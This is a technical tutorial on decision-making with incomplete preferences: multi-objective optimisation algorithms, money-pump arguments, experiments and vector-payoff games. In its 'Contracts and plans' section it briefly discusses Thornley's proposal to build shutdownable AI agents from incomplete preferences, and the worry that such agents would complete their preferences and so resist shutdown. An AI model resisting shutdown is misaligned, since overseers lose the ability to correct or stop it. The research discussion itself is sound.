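4. Keep the candidate if the largest s is zero. The program's dual solution then gives weights under which the candidate is best. If s is positive, the probabilities describe a better lottery, and s is the cost of randomising, on every utility, at which that lottery would stop being better.
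5. If the decision-maker has Pareto strict preferences, apply Benson's test to the lotteries as well.

In the running example, s is ⅓ for D and zero for A, B, C and F. F then fails Benson's test because of A. If the decision-maker has bounds on the weights, the same program works with the transformed scores.

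## Compute the set when the options cannot be listed

Someone dividing money among twenty shares has infinitely many options, so they cannot compare every pair. If the problem is convex, an algorithm can enclose the whole frontier between two polyhedra and stop when the gap is small enough. Otherwise, the usual approach is to solve a series of single-objective problems that can find options that weighted sums miss.

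### Check that the problem is convex

The algorithms for convex problems need a convex set of options and concave utilities. For a cone K other than the default, the weighted totals under the weights in the dual cone must be concave, instead of the utilities themselves. Suppose the options are numbers x, with u₁ = −x² and u₂ = x²/4. The second utility is not concave, but under the wider cone, where neither utility's weight is more than twice the other's, the transformed scores 2u₁ + u₂ = −1¾x² and u₁ + 2u₂ = −½x² are both concave.

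The problem must also be bounded, meaning that some vector is at least as good as every available one. This always holds when the set of options is closed and bounded and the utilities are continuous.

Rudloff and Ulus call the closure of Y − K the lower image. It contains every vector at or below an available vector, and the limits of such vectors. In a convex problem the lower image is convex, and the weakly maximal vectors lie on its boundary.

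### Trap the frontier between two polyhedra

Benson-type algorithms are named after the same Benson as the test for strict maximality, who published one for linear problems in 1998. Salomon and colleagues illustrate how they work with a small problem. When the problem is restated for utilities, every vector with u₁² + u₂² ≤ 1 is available, so the frontier is the arc from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

1. Maximise each utility separately. This gives (1, 0) and (0, 1), so no option has more than 1 on either utility. The outer approximation is everything at or below (1, 1), and the inner approximation is everything at or below the segment joining the two points.
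2. Pick the corner of the outer approximation that is farthest from the inner one. At first the only corner is (1, 1), which is 0.71 away.
3. Move from that corner towards the inner approximation until you reach the lower image, here at (0.71, 0.71).
4. Draw the line that touches the lower image there, u₁ + u₂ = 1.41, and discard everything beyond it. The corner (1, 1) disappears, and (1, 0.41) and (0.41, 1) replace it. Add the new point to the inner approximation.
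5. Repeat from step 2 until the farthest corner is within the tolerance.

| Points found | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corners of the outer approximation | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Largest gap | 0.71 | 0.16 | 0.039 | 0.0097 |

The gap shrinks to about a quarter each time the number of corners doubles. With three or more utilities, planes replace the lines, and finding the corners takes substantial computation.

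The coefficients of each touching line are weights under which the new point has the highest weighted total. Some weights may be zero, and step 1 sets all but one to zero, so the algorithm guarantees only that the options it returns are weakly maximal. For lotteries over the six options, maximising u₁ alone can return F instead of A.

### What a weak ε-solution guarantees

The output is a finite weak ε-solution. Let k be a vector in the interior of K, such as (1, 1). A finite list of weakly maximal options is a weak ε-solution if, for every available vector v, some mixture of the listed options' utility vectors is at least as good as v − εk. With k = (1, 1), the mixture falls short of v by at most ε on any utility. Mixing the listed options themselves in the same proportions gives an available option, because the set of options is convex, and its utilities are at least as high as the mixture's,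 because the utility functions are concave.

The list does not need to contain every maximal option. A, B and C are enough for lotteries over the six options, even with ε = 0, because every maximal lottery is a mixture of them.

The guarantee also does not make every listed option a good choice. F, B and C form a weak ε-solution with ε = ¼, even though this list includes F and leaves out A. The hardest vector for them to match is A's (4, 1), and a lottery with a ¾ chance of F and a ¼ chance of B is worth (3.75, 0.75), which is ¼ short in each coordinate.

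### MOCVXPY and a portfolio of twenty shares

Salomon and colleagues described MOCVXPY in 2025. It is a Python library that extends CVXPY, a package for ordinary convex optimisation. Users write the objectives and constraints much as they would on paper. They can specify an ordering cone by its inequalities or its edges, or use the default. The library checks convexity first and stops with an error if the check fails. It returns the options it finds, their objective values and the weights that select them.

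The library's default algorithm is like the one above. A second algorithm finds the nearest point of the lower image instead of moving in a chosen direction. A third, AdEnA, encloses the frontier in boxes rather than polyhedra.

In one of the worked problems, an investor divides money among the shares of 20 technology companies. Each share's expected return and the covariances between shares come from data for December 1989 to April 2018. The objectives are a high expected return and a low risk, and the fractions of the money put into each company must be non-negative and add up to 1. Salomon and colleagues replace the standard deviation with the variance, which ranks portfolios by risk in the same order and makes the problem simpler. The library solved it in under two seconds on an Apple Mac.

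These algorithms typically use tolerances between 10⁻¹ and 10⁻³, compared with 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁸ for single-objective solvers. Close to the frontier, the remaining subproblems have such small feasible regions that solvers stop making progress. For linear problems, such as choosing among lotteries over finitely many options, Salomon and colleagues recommend specialised programs such as Bensolve, which can find the exact polyhedron.

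### Prices for a committee with two utilities

Rudloff and Ulus use a Benson-type algorithm to find the prices at which an investor with incomplete preferences would buy or sell a payoff. Their simplest example has one probability distribution and a committee of two with the utilities u₁(x) = 1 − e⁻ˣ and u₂(x) = log((x + 10)/10) for final wealth x.

The committee has 10 in cash. It can trade a share that costs 4 and will be worth either 10 or 2. It cannot trade a second asset, which will be worth either 8 or 4. The four combinations of values are equally likely, and the interest rate is zero. A contract pays the combined value of the share and the second asset, which will be 18, 14, 10 or 6.

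Without trading, the first member finds the contract exactly as good as a certain 7.37, and the second finds it exactly as good as a certain 11.53. (Rudloff and Ulus give 11.09 for the second, which is the value for log x. The error does not affect the prices below.) No certain amount is equally good for both, so the usual certainty equivalent does not exist. Rudloff and Ulus replace it with two bounds. The committee finds the contract at least as good as any certain amount up to 7.37, and finds any certain amount of 11.53 or more at least as good as the contract.

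Prices take trading into account. Buying at price p is at least as good as not buying if, for every utility vector the committee could reach without the contract, it can reach one at least as high on both utilities by buying. Equivalently, the lower image with the contract at price p contains the lower image without it.

This example can be solved by hand. The committee can sell the share short for 4, which cancels the contract's exposure to it. It then holds 4 in cash plus the second asset, worth 10 in total, give or take 2. So buying the contract below 8 or selling it above 12 would guarantee a gain.

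For the first member, a gamble of plus or minus 2 is as bad as losing ln cosh 2, or about 1.325, whatever their wealth. They would therefore pay at most 8.675 for the contract, while the second member alone would pay up to about 9.88. Adding the contract at 8.675 to any position the committee might have held without it leaves u₁ unchanged, and it raises u₂ for every position on the frontier. The committee therefore buys at prices up to 8.675, and by the same reasoning it sells at 11.325 or more. Between these prices, it does not prefer either trade to doing nothing. At exactly 8.675, the tie is of the same kind as between B and D, since one utility is equal and the other is higher.

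Most such problems have no solution by hand, so Rudloff and Ulus bound the highest buying price from both sides:

1. Run the algorithm on the problem without the contract, to get a finite list of positions and the weights that select them.
2. Find the highest price at which the committee can match the best weighted total for each of those weights. This may be too high, because some other weights might rule it out.
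3. Find the highest price at which the committee can reach the utilities of each listed position plus ε. This may be too low, because the extra ε makes the requirement stricter than it has to be.

| ε | Lower bound from step 3 | Upper bound from step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | none | 8.6750 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 8.3859 | 8.6750 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 8.6496 | 8.6750 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 8.6725 | 8.6750 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 8.6747 | 8.6750 |

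With a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, step 3 finds no acceptable price. The utility u₁ can never exceed 1, and with 10 in cash the first member already expects a utility within 0.00004 of that limit, so no price can add another 0.0001. A tolerance has to be small compared with the differences in utility that matter, and these can be tiny when a utility flattens out.

Prices can also be vectors. In an example with two currencies and exchange costs, a buyer holds 0.2 of the first currency and 0.45 of the second, and is willing to pay both for a contract. Exchanging everything into one currency would leave at most 0.605 of the first or 0.63 of the second. The equivalent single-currency prices are 0.649 and 0.662, so the buyer could not pay either. The set of acceptable price vectors is unbounded under the default cone, because the buyer can always offer more of one currency in return for some of the other.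 Rudloff and Ulus widen the ordering cone to include these exchanges, which makes the problem bounded.

#### Infinitely many criteria

The investor in Xia trades continuously and consumes several goods. The parameters of the investor's utilities are known only to lie within a range, so whether a policy is weakly maximal depends on infinitely many criteria.

If an investor wants a high return and a low variance but does not know how averse to risk they are, each possible utility is the expected return minus some multiple of the variance, so return and variance are the only criteria needed, as in the portfolio problem above. In one of Xia's examples, the investor's aversion to risk and the attention they pay to one of the goods are both imprecise and change over time, and no finite list of criteria is enough. The weighted sum then becomes an integral, with the weight spread over the whole range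 of parameters.

### Scalarisations for problems that are not convex

Without convexity, maximising a weighted sum can miss strictly maximal options such as G from the previous section, worth (2, 3.2). When lotteries are not allowed, every choice of weights gives B or C a higher total than G. Other scalarisations can find G.

The ε-constraint method maximises one utility and sets a minimum, ε, for each of the others. If we maximise u₁ and require u₂ to be at least 3.2, we get G. We can find any strictly maximal option by using its own utilities as the minimums. But if we require u₂ to be at least 2, B and D tie on u₁, so a solver may return D. If a minimum is too high, no option meets it, and if it is too low, it has no effect.

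Pascoletti and Serafini's method starts from a reference vector a and a direction r with positive components. It finds the largest t for which some option has uᵢ(x) ≥ aᵢ + t·rᵢ for every i. This is the same as maximising the smallest value of (uᵢ(x) − aᵢ)/rᵢ, so the method generalises the test for weak maximality, where a is the candidate's own vector and every rᵢ is 1. Since t can be negative, the method still gives an answer when the reference vector is badly chosen. If r instead has one positive component and the rest are zero, the method reduces to the ε-constraint method.

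In the weighted Chebyshev method, a is a target higher than anything available, and the same problem minimises the largest scaled shortfall (aᵢ − uᵢ(x))/rᵢ. With a target of (5, 5) and r = (3, 1.8), G's largest scaled shortfall is 1, and the next smallest is B's, at 1.11. Changing r alone can reach every weakly maximal option, because setting each rᵢ to that option's own aᵢ − uᵢ(x) makes it a solution, possibly tied with others.

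| Method | What a solution is | What it can find as the settings vary |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | strictly maximal if all weights are positive, otherwise weakly maximal | every weakly maximal option if Y − K is convex |
| ε-constraint | weakly maximal | every strictly maximal option, but not every weakly maximal one |
| Pascoletti–Serafini, Chebyshev | weakly maximal | every weakly maximal option |

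Ties allow a solution to be only weakly maximal. With the target (5, 5) and r = (2, 3), B and D both have a largest shortfall of 1. Adding a small multiple of the total shortfall, say 0.01, to the largest one breaks the tie in B's favour, by 1.04 to 1.05. Every solution of this modified problem is strictly maximal, because an improvement on it would lower the total shortfall without raising the largest one. However, the modified problem may miss maximal options where a small loss in one utility allows a large gain in another.

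### A comparison on the design of structures

These results assume that the solver finds the best solution to each single-objective problem. In topology optimisation, the task of choosing which cells of a grid should be solid material, solvers usually find only a local optimum. De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder (2026), in *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization*, compared weighted sums, the ε-constraint method and Pascoletti and Serafini's method on such problems. They ran the ε-constraint method twice for each problem, optimising a different objective each time.

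They scored each set of designs by hypervolume, the size of the region of outcomes that at least one design in the set matches or beats, so higher is better. The table shows two of the problems, with 20 runs per method. Compliance measures how much a structure deforms under load, so lower is better for every objective here.

| Objectives | Pascoletti–Serafini | ε-constraint (two versions) | Weighted sum |
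|---|---|---|---|
| Volume and compliance | 0.4681 | 0.4652, 0.4644 | 0.4629 |
| Compliance and maximum stress | 0.1474 | 0.1463, 0.1448 | 0.1428 |

Pascoletti and Serafini's method also scored highest on a beam carrying two different loads. With material limited to 30% of the space, it reached 0.4234, and the better ε-constraint version reached 0.4217. In the last problem, which traded off compliance under a steady load against compliance under a vibrating one, the weighted sum scored highest, and the authors could not explain why.

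The first and last methods in the table differ in hypervolume by only about 1% and 3%, which is weak evidence on its own. The distribution of the designs is more informative. The weighted sums crowded designs together where the frontier bent sharply and left gaps where it was not convex. Each ε-constraint version covered one end of the frontier well and the other poorly, while Pascoletti and Serafini's method mostly spaced designs evenly. De Weer and colleagues judged that no method described the frontier satisfactorily for the two-load beam at 30%.

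They explain the irregular frontiers with a small example, a frame of bars that must be light and stiff. They computed the exact frontier for each of three layouts. The overall frontier combines the best pieces of the three, and it jumps where the best layout changes from eight bars to four and then to two as the volume falls. The jumps arise because bars have a minimum thickness. Without that limit, the eight-bar layout would always be best and the frontier would be smooth.

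### Filter out spurious solutions

Comparing the returned options with each other does not always reveal which are only weakly maximal. In the list of F, B and C, neither B nor C is at least as good as F on both utilities, so this comparison does not rule out F. Benson's test searches all the available options and finds A, which is at least as good as F on both utilities and better on one.

Each option that fails the test can be replaced with the test's solution, which is strictly maximal. The list still meets the guarantee, because each replacement is at least as good as the original on every utility, so any mixture of options from the new list is at least as good as the matching mixture from the old one. This takes one extra optimisation per listed option.

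Rounding can let a candidate pass when it should fail, as in the earlier case where an error of 0.001 in D's u₁ disqualified B and let D pass. Such failures can be caught by allowing each utility to fall short of the candidate's by slightly more than the solver's error and looking for a large gain elsewhere. With an allowance of 0.01, B qualifies again, and its one-point gain on u₂ shows that D should be excluded.

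On non-convex problems, Benson's test may stop at a local optimum and miss a better option. De Weer and colleagues found no designs that were only weakly maximal, but many that another design beat outright because the solver had stopped at a poor layout. The practical remedy is to use several methods and starting points, pool the results, and remove every design that another one beats. For longer beams, repeating the runs from 20 starting designs showed that asymmetric designs beat symmetric ones in places.

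A design that survives this may still not be maximal, because a better one may never have turned up. Enclosing the frontier in boxes can give a guarantee. According to Salomon and colleagues, if the shortest side of every box is below ε, every available vector inside the boxes is maximal to within ε. The original AdEnA can do this for nonconvex problems, but the version in MOCVXPY cannot.

Solving a simplified problem can produce solutions that are not available options. Salomon and colleagues minimise the generating cost and the power losses of a small electricity network, whose equations are not convex. They drop one condition to make the problem convex, solve it, and check which solutions meet the dropped condition, as most do. Dropping a condition can only add options, so if nothing in the larger set beats a solution on every objective, nothing in the original set does either. Every solution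 that passes the check is therefore at least weakly maximal in the original problem. The solutions that fail must be discarded, but their values still limit how good the original options can be.

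## Choose one option from the set

Strict maximality leaves A, B and C on the list, and weak maximality adds D and F. The decision-maker still has to choose one. There are several ways to do so, and some that work well for a single choice do badly over a series of choices.

### Ways to finish

Removing D and F loses nothing on either utility as long as B and A are available. This step should come before any tie-breaker, because a rule such as "take the most familiar option" could otherwise select D.

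Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, proposes a stricter rule, Strong Maximality, for people whose preferences are not fully transitive. Suppose a decision-maker prefers B to D and finds a new option, D′, exactly as good as D, but has never compared D′ with B. D′ passes the ordinary test for maximality because they prefer nothing to it. Strong Maximality removes D′ because it is only as good as D, which has already been removed. The rule makes no difference when preferences are transitive, because the decision-maker would then prefer B to D′ and the ordinary test would remove D′ too.

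#### A secondary criterion

Familiarity is a reasonable way to choose among A, B and C, but applying it pair by pair can lead to cyclic choices. Suppose D is the most familiar option, then A, then B. The decision-maker prefers B to D, so they choose B. They have no preference between D and A or between A and B, so they choose the more familiar option in each pair, D over A and A over B. Evren mentions a model by Manzini and Mariotti that explains intransitive choices by a two-stage procedure of this kind.

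Someone could profit from this cycle. The decision-maker swaps B for A, then A for D, and then gives up 0.1 of u₂ to get B back, which leaves them with (3, 2.9). If all three options are available at once, the decision-maker drops D and takes A, and no cycle arises.

Options that nobody should choose can also influence the choice. Evren describes a model by Ok, Ortoleva and Riella in which people lean towards an option that clearly beats another on the menu. Only B beats D and only A beats F, so keeping D on the menu favours B, and keeping F favours A.

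#### Settling on weights, or learning more about them

Fixing positive weights picks out C, B or A, depending on how much of the weight goes to u₁. But the decision-maker then has to adopt an exchange rate between the utilities that they said they did not have, and keep it. Someone who gives u₁ 80% of the weight swaps B for A. If they later give it 20%, they will swap A for an option worth (2, 2), which is worse than B on both utilities.

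They could instead find out more about their trade-offs. Here it is enough to ask whether they would give up one point of u₁ for two of u₂ (the move from A to B), and whether they would give up two points of u₁ for one of u₂ (the move from B to C).

Whatever the weights, B's weighted total is at most 1 point below the best available, whereas A and C can each be 3 points below. Someone who would otherwise choose B therefore gains at most 1 point by learning their weights, and shouldn't give up more than that to learn them.

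The answers can depend on how the question is asked. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) cites work by Tversky and colleagues, who found that people's answers differed systematically depending on whether they were asked to choose between two options or to give the value that would make the two equally good. It is safer to ask both ways and treat a pair as still undecided if the answers disagree.

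#### Randomising

Choosing among A, B and C with equal chances gives expected utilities of (2⅔, 2⅔), which is worse than taking B. For a committee of two, taking B treats the members as equally as a coin toss between A and C would, and is better for both. A decision-maker who wants to randomise should keep to the maximal lotteries found earlier, which mix only A with B or only B with C.

#### Keeping the status quo

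The decision-maker can also keep what they have unless they strictly prefer something else. They then never need to compare A, B and C, and no series of swaps can make them worse off. But the option they end up with depends on the one they started with. Under Pareto strict preference, someone who holds D swaps it for B, while someone who holds A keeps it.

### Losing by permitted steps

Let H be an extra option worth (2, 2). Nobody with either kind of preference would swap B for H directly. But someone with unanimous strict preference may swap B for D, because the two tie on u₁, and then D for H, because those tie on u₂, ending up lower by a point on both utilities.

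Under Pareto strict preference, they refuse both of these swaps. They can lose the same amount only by swapping through an option that they can't compare with B or H, such as A, as in the earlier swaps from B⁺ through A to B.

Despite this protection, someone who accepts every swap they don't object to can lose heavily under either notion of strict preference. Under unanimous strict preference, two swaps can lead from B to any vector, for example through (3, −100) to (−100, −100). Under Pareto strict preference, every swap has to offer a gain on some utility, but the gain can be tiny, as in the route through (3.01, −100) to (−100, −99.99).

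Keeping the status quo prevents these losses but can miss gains. Suppose someone holds H, prefers B to H, and could swap H for A and then A for B. If they prefer neither A to H nor B to A, they keep H.

### The money-pump argument

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, argues from cases like these that rational preferences must be complete. The route from B through A to H doesn't settle the matter, because the decision-maker might make the first swap and refuse the second, and the exploiter would then have merely exchanged A for B. Gustafsson calls a money pump forcing if rationality requires the victim to go along with it at every step. To build one, he first derives a rule of precaution:

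1. Someone who makes both swaps acts irrationally, because they end up with H when they could have kept B.
2. If a sequence of choices is irrational, and the person's preferences and beliefs are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
3. The second choice is not irrational, because by then only A and H are available and the person prefers neither.
4. So the first choice is irrational. Whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the person in fact does later, so swapping B for A is irrational even for someone who would then have kept A.

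The decision-maker should therefore avoid a path that could lead to something worse than the alternative but not to anything better. Now suppose they hold B and know that they will receive up to four offers. Accepting one ends the series.

| Offer | If they accept | If they refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2.9, 2.9) | offer 2 |
| 2 | (2.8, 2.8) | offer 3 |
| 3 | A, worth (4, 1) | offer 4 |
| 4 | (3.9, 0.9) | keep B, worth (3, 3) |

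We can reason backwards from the last offer. At offer 4 they might accept or refuse. Refusing offer 3 could therefore lead to (3.9, 0.9), which is worse than A, but not to anything better than A, so they accept A. At offer 2 the choice is between (2.8, 2.8) and A, and they might again choose either one. Refusing offer 1 could therefore lead to (2.8, 2.8), which is worse than (2.9, 2.9), but not to anything better. So they accept offer 1 and lose 0.1 on both utilities, although they could have kept B by refusing every offer. Gustafsson adds that an exploiter could chain such schemes together until the victim would pay a large sum to escape them.

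The natural reply is that the decision-maker should refuse all four offers. Refusing offer 3 is risky only if they might accept offer 4, and that is up to them. Gustafsson discusses a similar objection about someone who is certain how they will break a later tie. He answers that none of his premises depends on what the person expects to do. He grants that the objection would succeed if it were irrational to depart from one's own tie-breaking rule, but that would contradict his assumption that only the options still available should matter to a choice (Decision-Tree Separability). Step 3 depends on this assumption.

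Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, argues that money-pump arguments are not theorems, because they need substantive assumptions, and that one crucial assumption is probably false. He recommends the first section's policy of refusing any option worse than one already turned down. This policy violates separability, since someone who gave up B for A must refuse H, while someone who started with A may take it.

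Gustafsson treats the option turned down earlier as a sunk cost, which should no longer matter. But a sunk cost is a loss that no present choice can undo, and a decision-maker choosing between A and H can still avoid ending up worse off than if they had kept B. That seems a good enough reason to take B into account, and without separability the argument fails.

### Contracts and plans

John Wentworth and David Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that people with incomplete preferences do better by completing them. In their example, two friends choose a pizza together, and each can veto a change. Mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy correspond to H, B and A. Both friends prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but one vetoes the swap from mushroom to anchovy and the other vetoes the swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Both would gain from a contract in which each gives up a veto.

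Suppose, for example, there is a 20% chance that they hold H and someone offers A, and an 80% chance that they hold A and someone offers B. Refusing both offers has an expected value of (3.6, 1.2). Accepting both gives (3.2, 2.6), which lowers the expected value of u₁, so the holder of u₁ would not sign. Wentworth and Lorell's remedy is to randomise the contract. If they always accept A for H, but accept B for A only a quarter of the time, the chance of ending up with A stays at 80% and the other 20% moves from H to B. The expected value is then (3.8, 1.4), which is better for both.

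Wentworth and Lorell conclude that preferences are stable only if a single utility function can describe them. They were responding to Thornley's proposal to use incomplete preferences to design AI agents that can be shut down. The proposal might not work if such agents tended to complete their preferences.

In a comment on the post, Thornley replies that the contract only beats a short-sighted policy of vetoing any swap that lowers one of the utilities. He suggests the Caprice Rule, which forbids a sequence of swaps if another available sequence leads to a result at least as good on every utility and better on one. Under this rule, someone who holds H and can see that A can later be swapped for B goes to B without a contract. Wentworth objects that people often don't know which swaps will be available later.

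We can answer much of this objection by applying the rule to plans and giving each possible offer a probability. Suppose the two situations in the example are equally likely.

| Plan | Expected utilities |
|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | (3, 1.5) |
| Accept both | (3.5, 2) |
| Accept only A for H | (4, 1) |
| Accept only B for A | (2.5, 2.5) |

Accepting both offers beats refusing both, so a planner avoids the loss the contract was meant to prevent. But the other three plans remain incomparable, so the planner doesn't need complete preferences to avoid it.

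The planner also has no reason to abandon a maximal plan partway. If a better continuation were available at some point, including it in the plan would have raised the plan's initial expected utilities by the gain multiplied by the chance of reaching that point. But the planner has to follow the plan even when indecisive about the next step, so their choice again depends on more than the options still available.

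Someone who plans to accept both offers behaves as if they ranked B above A and A above H. In that sense, they have completed their preferences by choosing a plan. But if they faced the same situation again, they could plan to accept only A, which someone with that fixed ranking would not do.

### Do people have incomplete preferences?

Choices alone don't easily reveal indecision, because people who have to choose will pick something even if they are undecided. One approach is to let people pay to avoid choosing, since someone who is merely indifferent has no reason to pay. In *Are preferences complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) let participants pay a small cost to postpone a choice between a lottery and a sure amount until another session a week later. From the number who paid, they concluded that preferences are "significantly incomplete". However, someone with complete preferences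 might also pay for the delay if they expected their tastes or circumstances to change.

Later designs address this problem. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) used 75 sets of lotteries and let participants answer "I'm not choosing now" at a cost, but made them choose at the end of the same session. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) lets people select several options. If they select everything on a menu, they receive one of the options at random, at no cost. If they select only some and later switch to an option they had left out, they lose part of their cash reward.

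#### Known and unknown odds

Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, gave participants 21 choices between two urns with a prize of €15. Urn A had a known chance of winning, which fell from 100% to 0% in steps of five percentage points. Urn B held red and black balls in unknown proportions, which stayed the same throughout. Participants could also say they were indifferent, in which case a fair random device chose for them. Someone who assigns a single probability to winning with urn B should use this option at most once, when the two chances match. Someone who considers every probability from 33% to 47% reasonable might use it at 35%, 40% and 45%.

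Cettolin and Riedl removed participants who had made plainly inferior choices, which left 35. Of these, 48% used the indifference option at least twice, 29% used it once and 23% never did. In a second experiment, a sure €7.50 replaced urn B, and 90% used the option at most once, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation for its repeated use in the first. In a third, the prize for urn B rose to €20, and about 60% used the option at least twice. As the theory of multiple beliefs predicts, participants tended to use it at higher known chances of winning, with significant increases at 55% and 60%. The theory also predicts more frequent use overall. The average rose from 2.1 times to 2.6, but the difference was not statistically significant.

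These results are good evidence of indecision about beliefs, although the groups were small. They give much less support for indecision about tastes, since very few people used the option repeatedly when all the odds were known.

#### Deliberate randomising

People often choose differently when they face the same lotteries again. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) note that researchers often take this as evidence against stable, complete and transitive preferences. But people might also choose differently because they were careless or changed their minds.

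In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (2015, published in a journal in 2017), Agranov and Ortoleva tested whether people vary their answers to a repeated question on purpose. Their 80 participants answered ten questions, each a choice between two lotteries. In one part, each question came up three times, far apart and without warning. In another, seven of the questions came up three times in a row, and participants knew this in advance. Only one randomly chosen round from these parts counted for payment, so varying one's answers amounted to choosing a lottery over the two options.

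Nine in ten participants varied their answers when the repetitions were far apart, and 71% did so when they came in a row. Almost all of this variation was in questions where neither option was clearly better, such as one between a lottery paying 38, 38, 38 or 77 tokens and another paying 16, 16, 94 or 94, with all four payoffs equally likely. At least once, 29% paid a token, worth five cents, to have a computer toss a coin between the two lotteries. Most people who varied their answers to consecutive repetitions said they did so deliberately, often to hedge. With stakes ten times as high, half of a new group still varied their answers to the one question they faced.

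However, hedging doesn't require incomplete preferences. In the model Agranov and Ortoleva favour, a person has several utility functions, converts a lottery into an equally good sure amount under each, and values the lottery at the lowest of these amounts. Every lottery then has a single value, so the person can rank them all, but they may still prefer a mixture of two options to either one. For example, someone who values each option at the lower of its two utilities gives A and C a value of 1 each, and a coin toss between them 2.5.

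Adeney, in *Motivating Mixtures*, designed an experiment to separate the possible reasons for mixing, and found that incomplete preferences explained only a small share of it. Models of stochastic choice fitted most of the mixing better. Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, replicated the variation that Agranov and Ortoleva found, and could not explain it by the difficulty of the task. People randomised more when salient features of the lotteries, such as the chances of extreme outcomes, favoured different lotteries. We would expect this from someone with several utilities, whether or not they have a way of combining them.

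Agranov and Ortoleva also included a question that resembles the choice between B and D. One lottery paid 17 tokens on two faces of a four-sided die and 18 on the other two, and the alternative paid 17 on every face. Only 6% of participants varied their answers to this question, compared with 39% to 51% on the four hard ones. People seem to have little trouble choosing an option that is never worse and sometimes better, at least when the improvement is easy to see and all payoffs are in money.

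## Apply the test in games

In a game, the utility vectors a player can reach depend on what the other players do, so a choice that is maximal against one move by an opponent may not be maximal against another. Each player applies the same tests as before to the vectors they can reach when the other players' choices are held fixed. An equilibrium is a combination of choices in which every player's choice passes.

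Shapley (1956), in *Equilibrium Points in Games with Vector Payoffs*, worked this out at the RAND Corporation for two players with opposed aims. In a note in the journal version (Shapley and Rigby, 1959), Fred Rigby explains where the problem came from. His operations research group had to analyse a combat situation in which one side tried to delay the other's movement. Each pair of strategies caused the moving side both delay and losses, and the group could not find an exchange rate between the two. They solved the game under several arbitrary weightings, which Rigby found unsatisfactory.

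### A game with two kinds of payoff

In a small game of the same kind, Column has to move troops by the north road (left) or the south road (right), and Row can block only the north road (top) or the south road (bottom). If Column takes the blocked road, Column suffers one unit of delay on the north road or one unit of losses on the south road. The payoff vector lists delay first and losses second. Row wants both to be high and Column wants both to be low.

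| | Left (north) | Right (south) |
|---|---|---|
| Top (block north) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Bottom (block south) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |

If Row plays top with probability p and Column plays left with probability q, the expected payoff is (pq, (1 − p)(1 − q)). Row's available vectors therefore depend on q:

| Column plays left | Row's vector from top | Row's vector from bottom | Maximal for Row | Weakly maximal for Row |
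|---|---|---|---|---|
| always | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | top only | every strategy |
| half the time | (½, 0) | (0, ½) | every strategy | every strategy |
| never | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | bottom only | every strategy |

The same happens to Column, with the signs reversed. If Row always blocks the north road, Column is delayed by one unit there and not at all on the south road, so only the south road passes the strict test. If Row sometimes blocks each road, each carries a risk that the other doesn't, so all of Column's strategies pass.

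Shapley calls a pair of strategies a **strong equilibrium point** if neither player can improve one component without worsening another, and a **weak equilibrium point** if neither player can improve every component at once.

Every pair of strategies in this game is a weak equilibrium point. When Row raises p, delay never falls and losses never rise, so Row cannot improve both by changing p. Column cannot improve both by changing its own strategy either.

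The strong equilibrium points are exactly the pairs in which p and q both lie strictly between 0 and 1. A pair in which either player's move is certain cannot be a strong equilibrium point, because the required moves form a cycle. If Column is certain to go north, Row must be certain to block the north road. Column must then go south, so Row must block the south road, and Column must go north again.

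In the top-left cell, Column takes the blocked road and suffers a unit of delay. Switching to the clear road would remove the delay without adding any losses, so Column forgoes a free improvement, as someone who chooses D over B does. The cell is still a weak equilibrium point because losses are already zero and switching can't reduce them. Row forgoes no improvement there, since blocking the other road would only lower the delay to zero.

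### Shapley's theorem

Shapley turns the vector game into ordinary games by letting each player weight the components separately:

- The weak equilibrium points are the ordinary equilibria of the games in which each player uses non-negative weights that are not all zero.
- The strong equilibrium points are the ordinary equilibria of the games in which each player uses positive weights.

Suppose Row gives delay a weight of a and losses 1 − a, while Column uses b and 1 − b. Row is willing to mix top and bottom only if they have the same weighted payoff. This requires aq = (1 − a)(1 − q), so Column must play left with probability q = 1 − a. Similarly, Column is willing to mix only if bp = (1 − b)(1 − p), so Row must play top with probability p = 1 − b.

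Each player's mixture depends on the other player's weights. If Row gives delay 80% of the weight, Column takes the north road, where the risk is delay, only 20% of the time.

Any pair (p, q) is an equilibrium for the weights a = 1 − q and b = 1 − p. The weights a, 1 − a, b and 1 − b are all positive exactly when p and q are strictly between 0 and 1, as the theorem requires. At top-left, where p = q = 1, a and b are both zero, so both players care only about losses, which neither can change alone.

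#### Why the theorem holds

1. Hold Column's strategy fixed. The vectors Row can reach form a convex set, because mixing strategies averages their payoff vectors.
2. At a weak equilibrium point, Row's vector is weakly maximal in this set. By the separation argument for a single decision-maker, it therefore has the highest total under some non-negative weights.
3. Hold Row's strategy fixed and do the same for Column, which gives a second set of weights.
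4. Neither player can now improve their own weighted total by switching, so the pair is an ordinary equilibrium of the weighted game.

The converse follows directly from the earlier results on weighted totals.

The weights found in steps 2 and 3 usually differ, so the weighted game is usually not zero-sum. If both players use the same weights, it is zero-sum and always has an equilibrium. Strong equilibrium points therefore exist whenever each player has finitely many pure strategies. But in the road game, using the same positive weights for both players gives only the pairs with p = q.

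The strong half of the theorem needs the reachable vectors to form a polyhedral set, which they do when there are finitely many pure strategies. Shapley enlarges this set by adding every vector that is worse than a reachable one. He then takes the smallest face of the enlarged set that contains Row's vector v, and a hyperplane that touches the set only along that face. The hyperplane's coefficients are the weights. If one of them were zero, the face would contain a vector worse than v. Since v is in the interior of the face, we could move slightly from v, directly away from that worse vector, and stay in the set. We would then reach a vector better than v, which is impossible because v is maximal.

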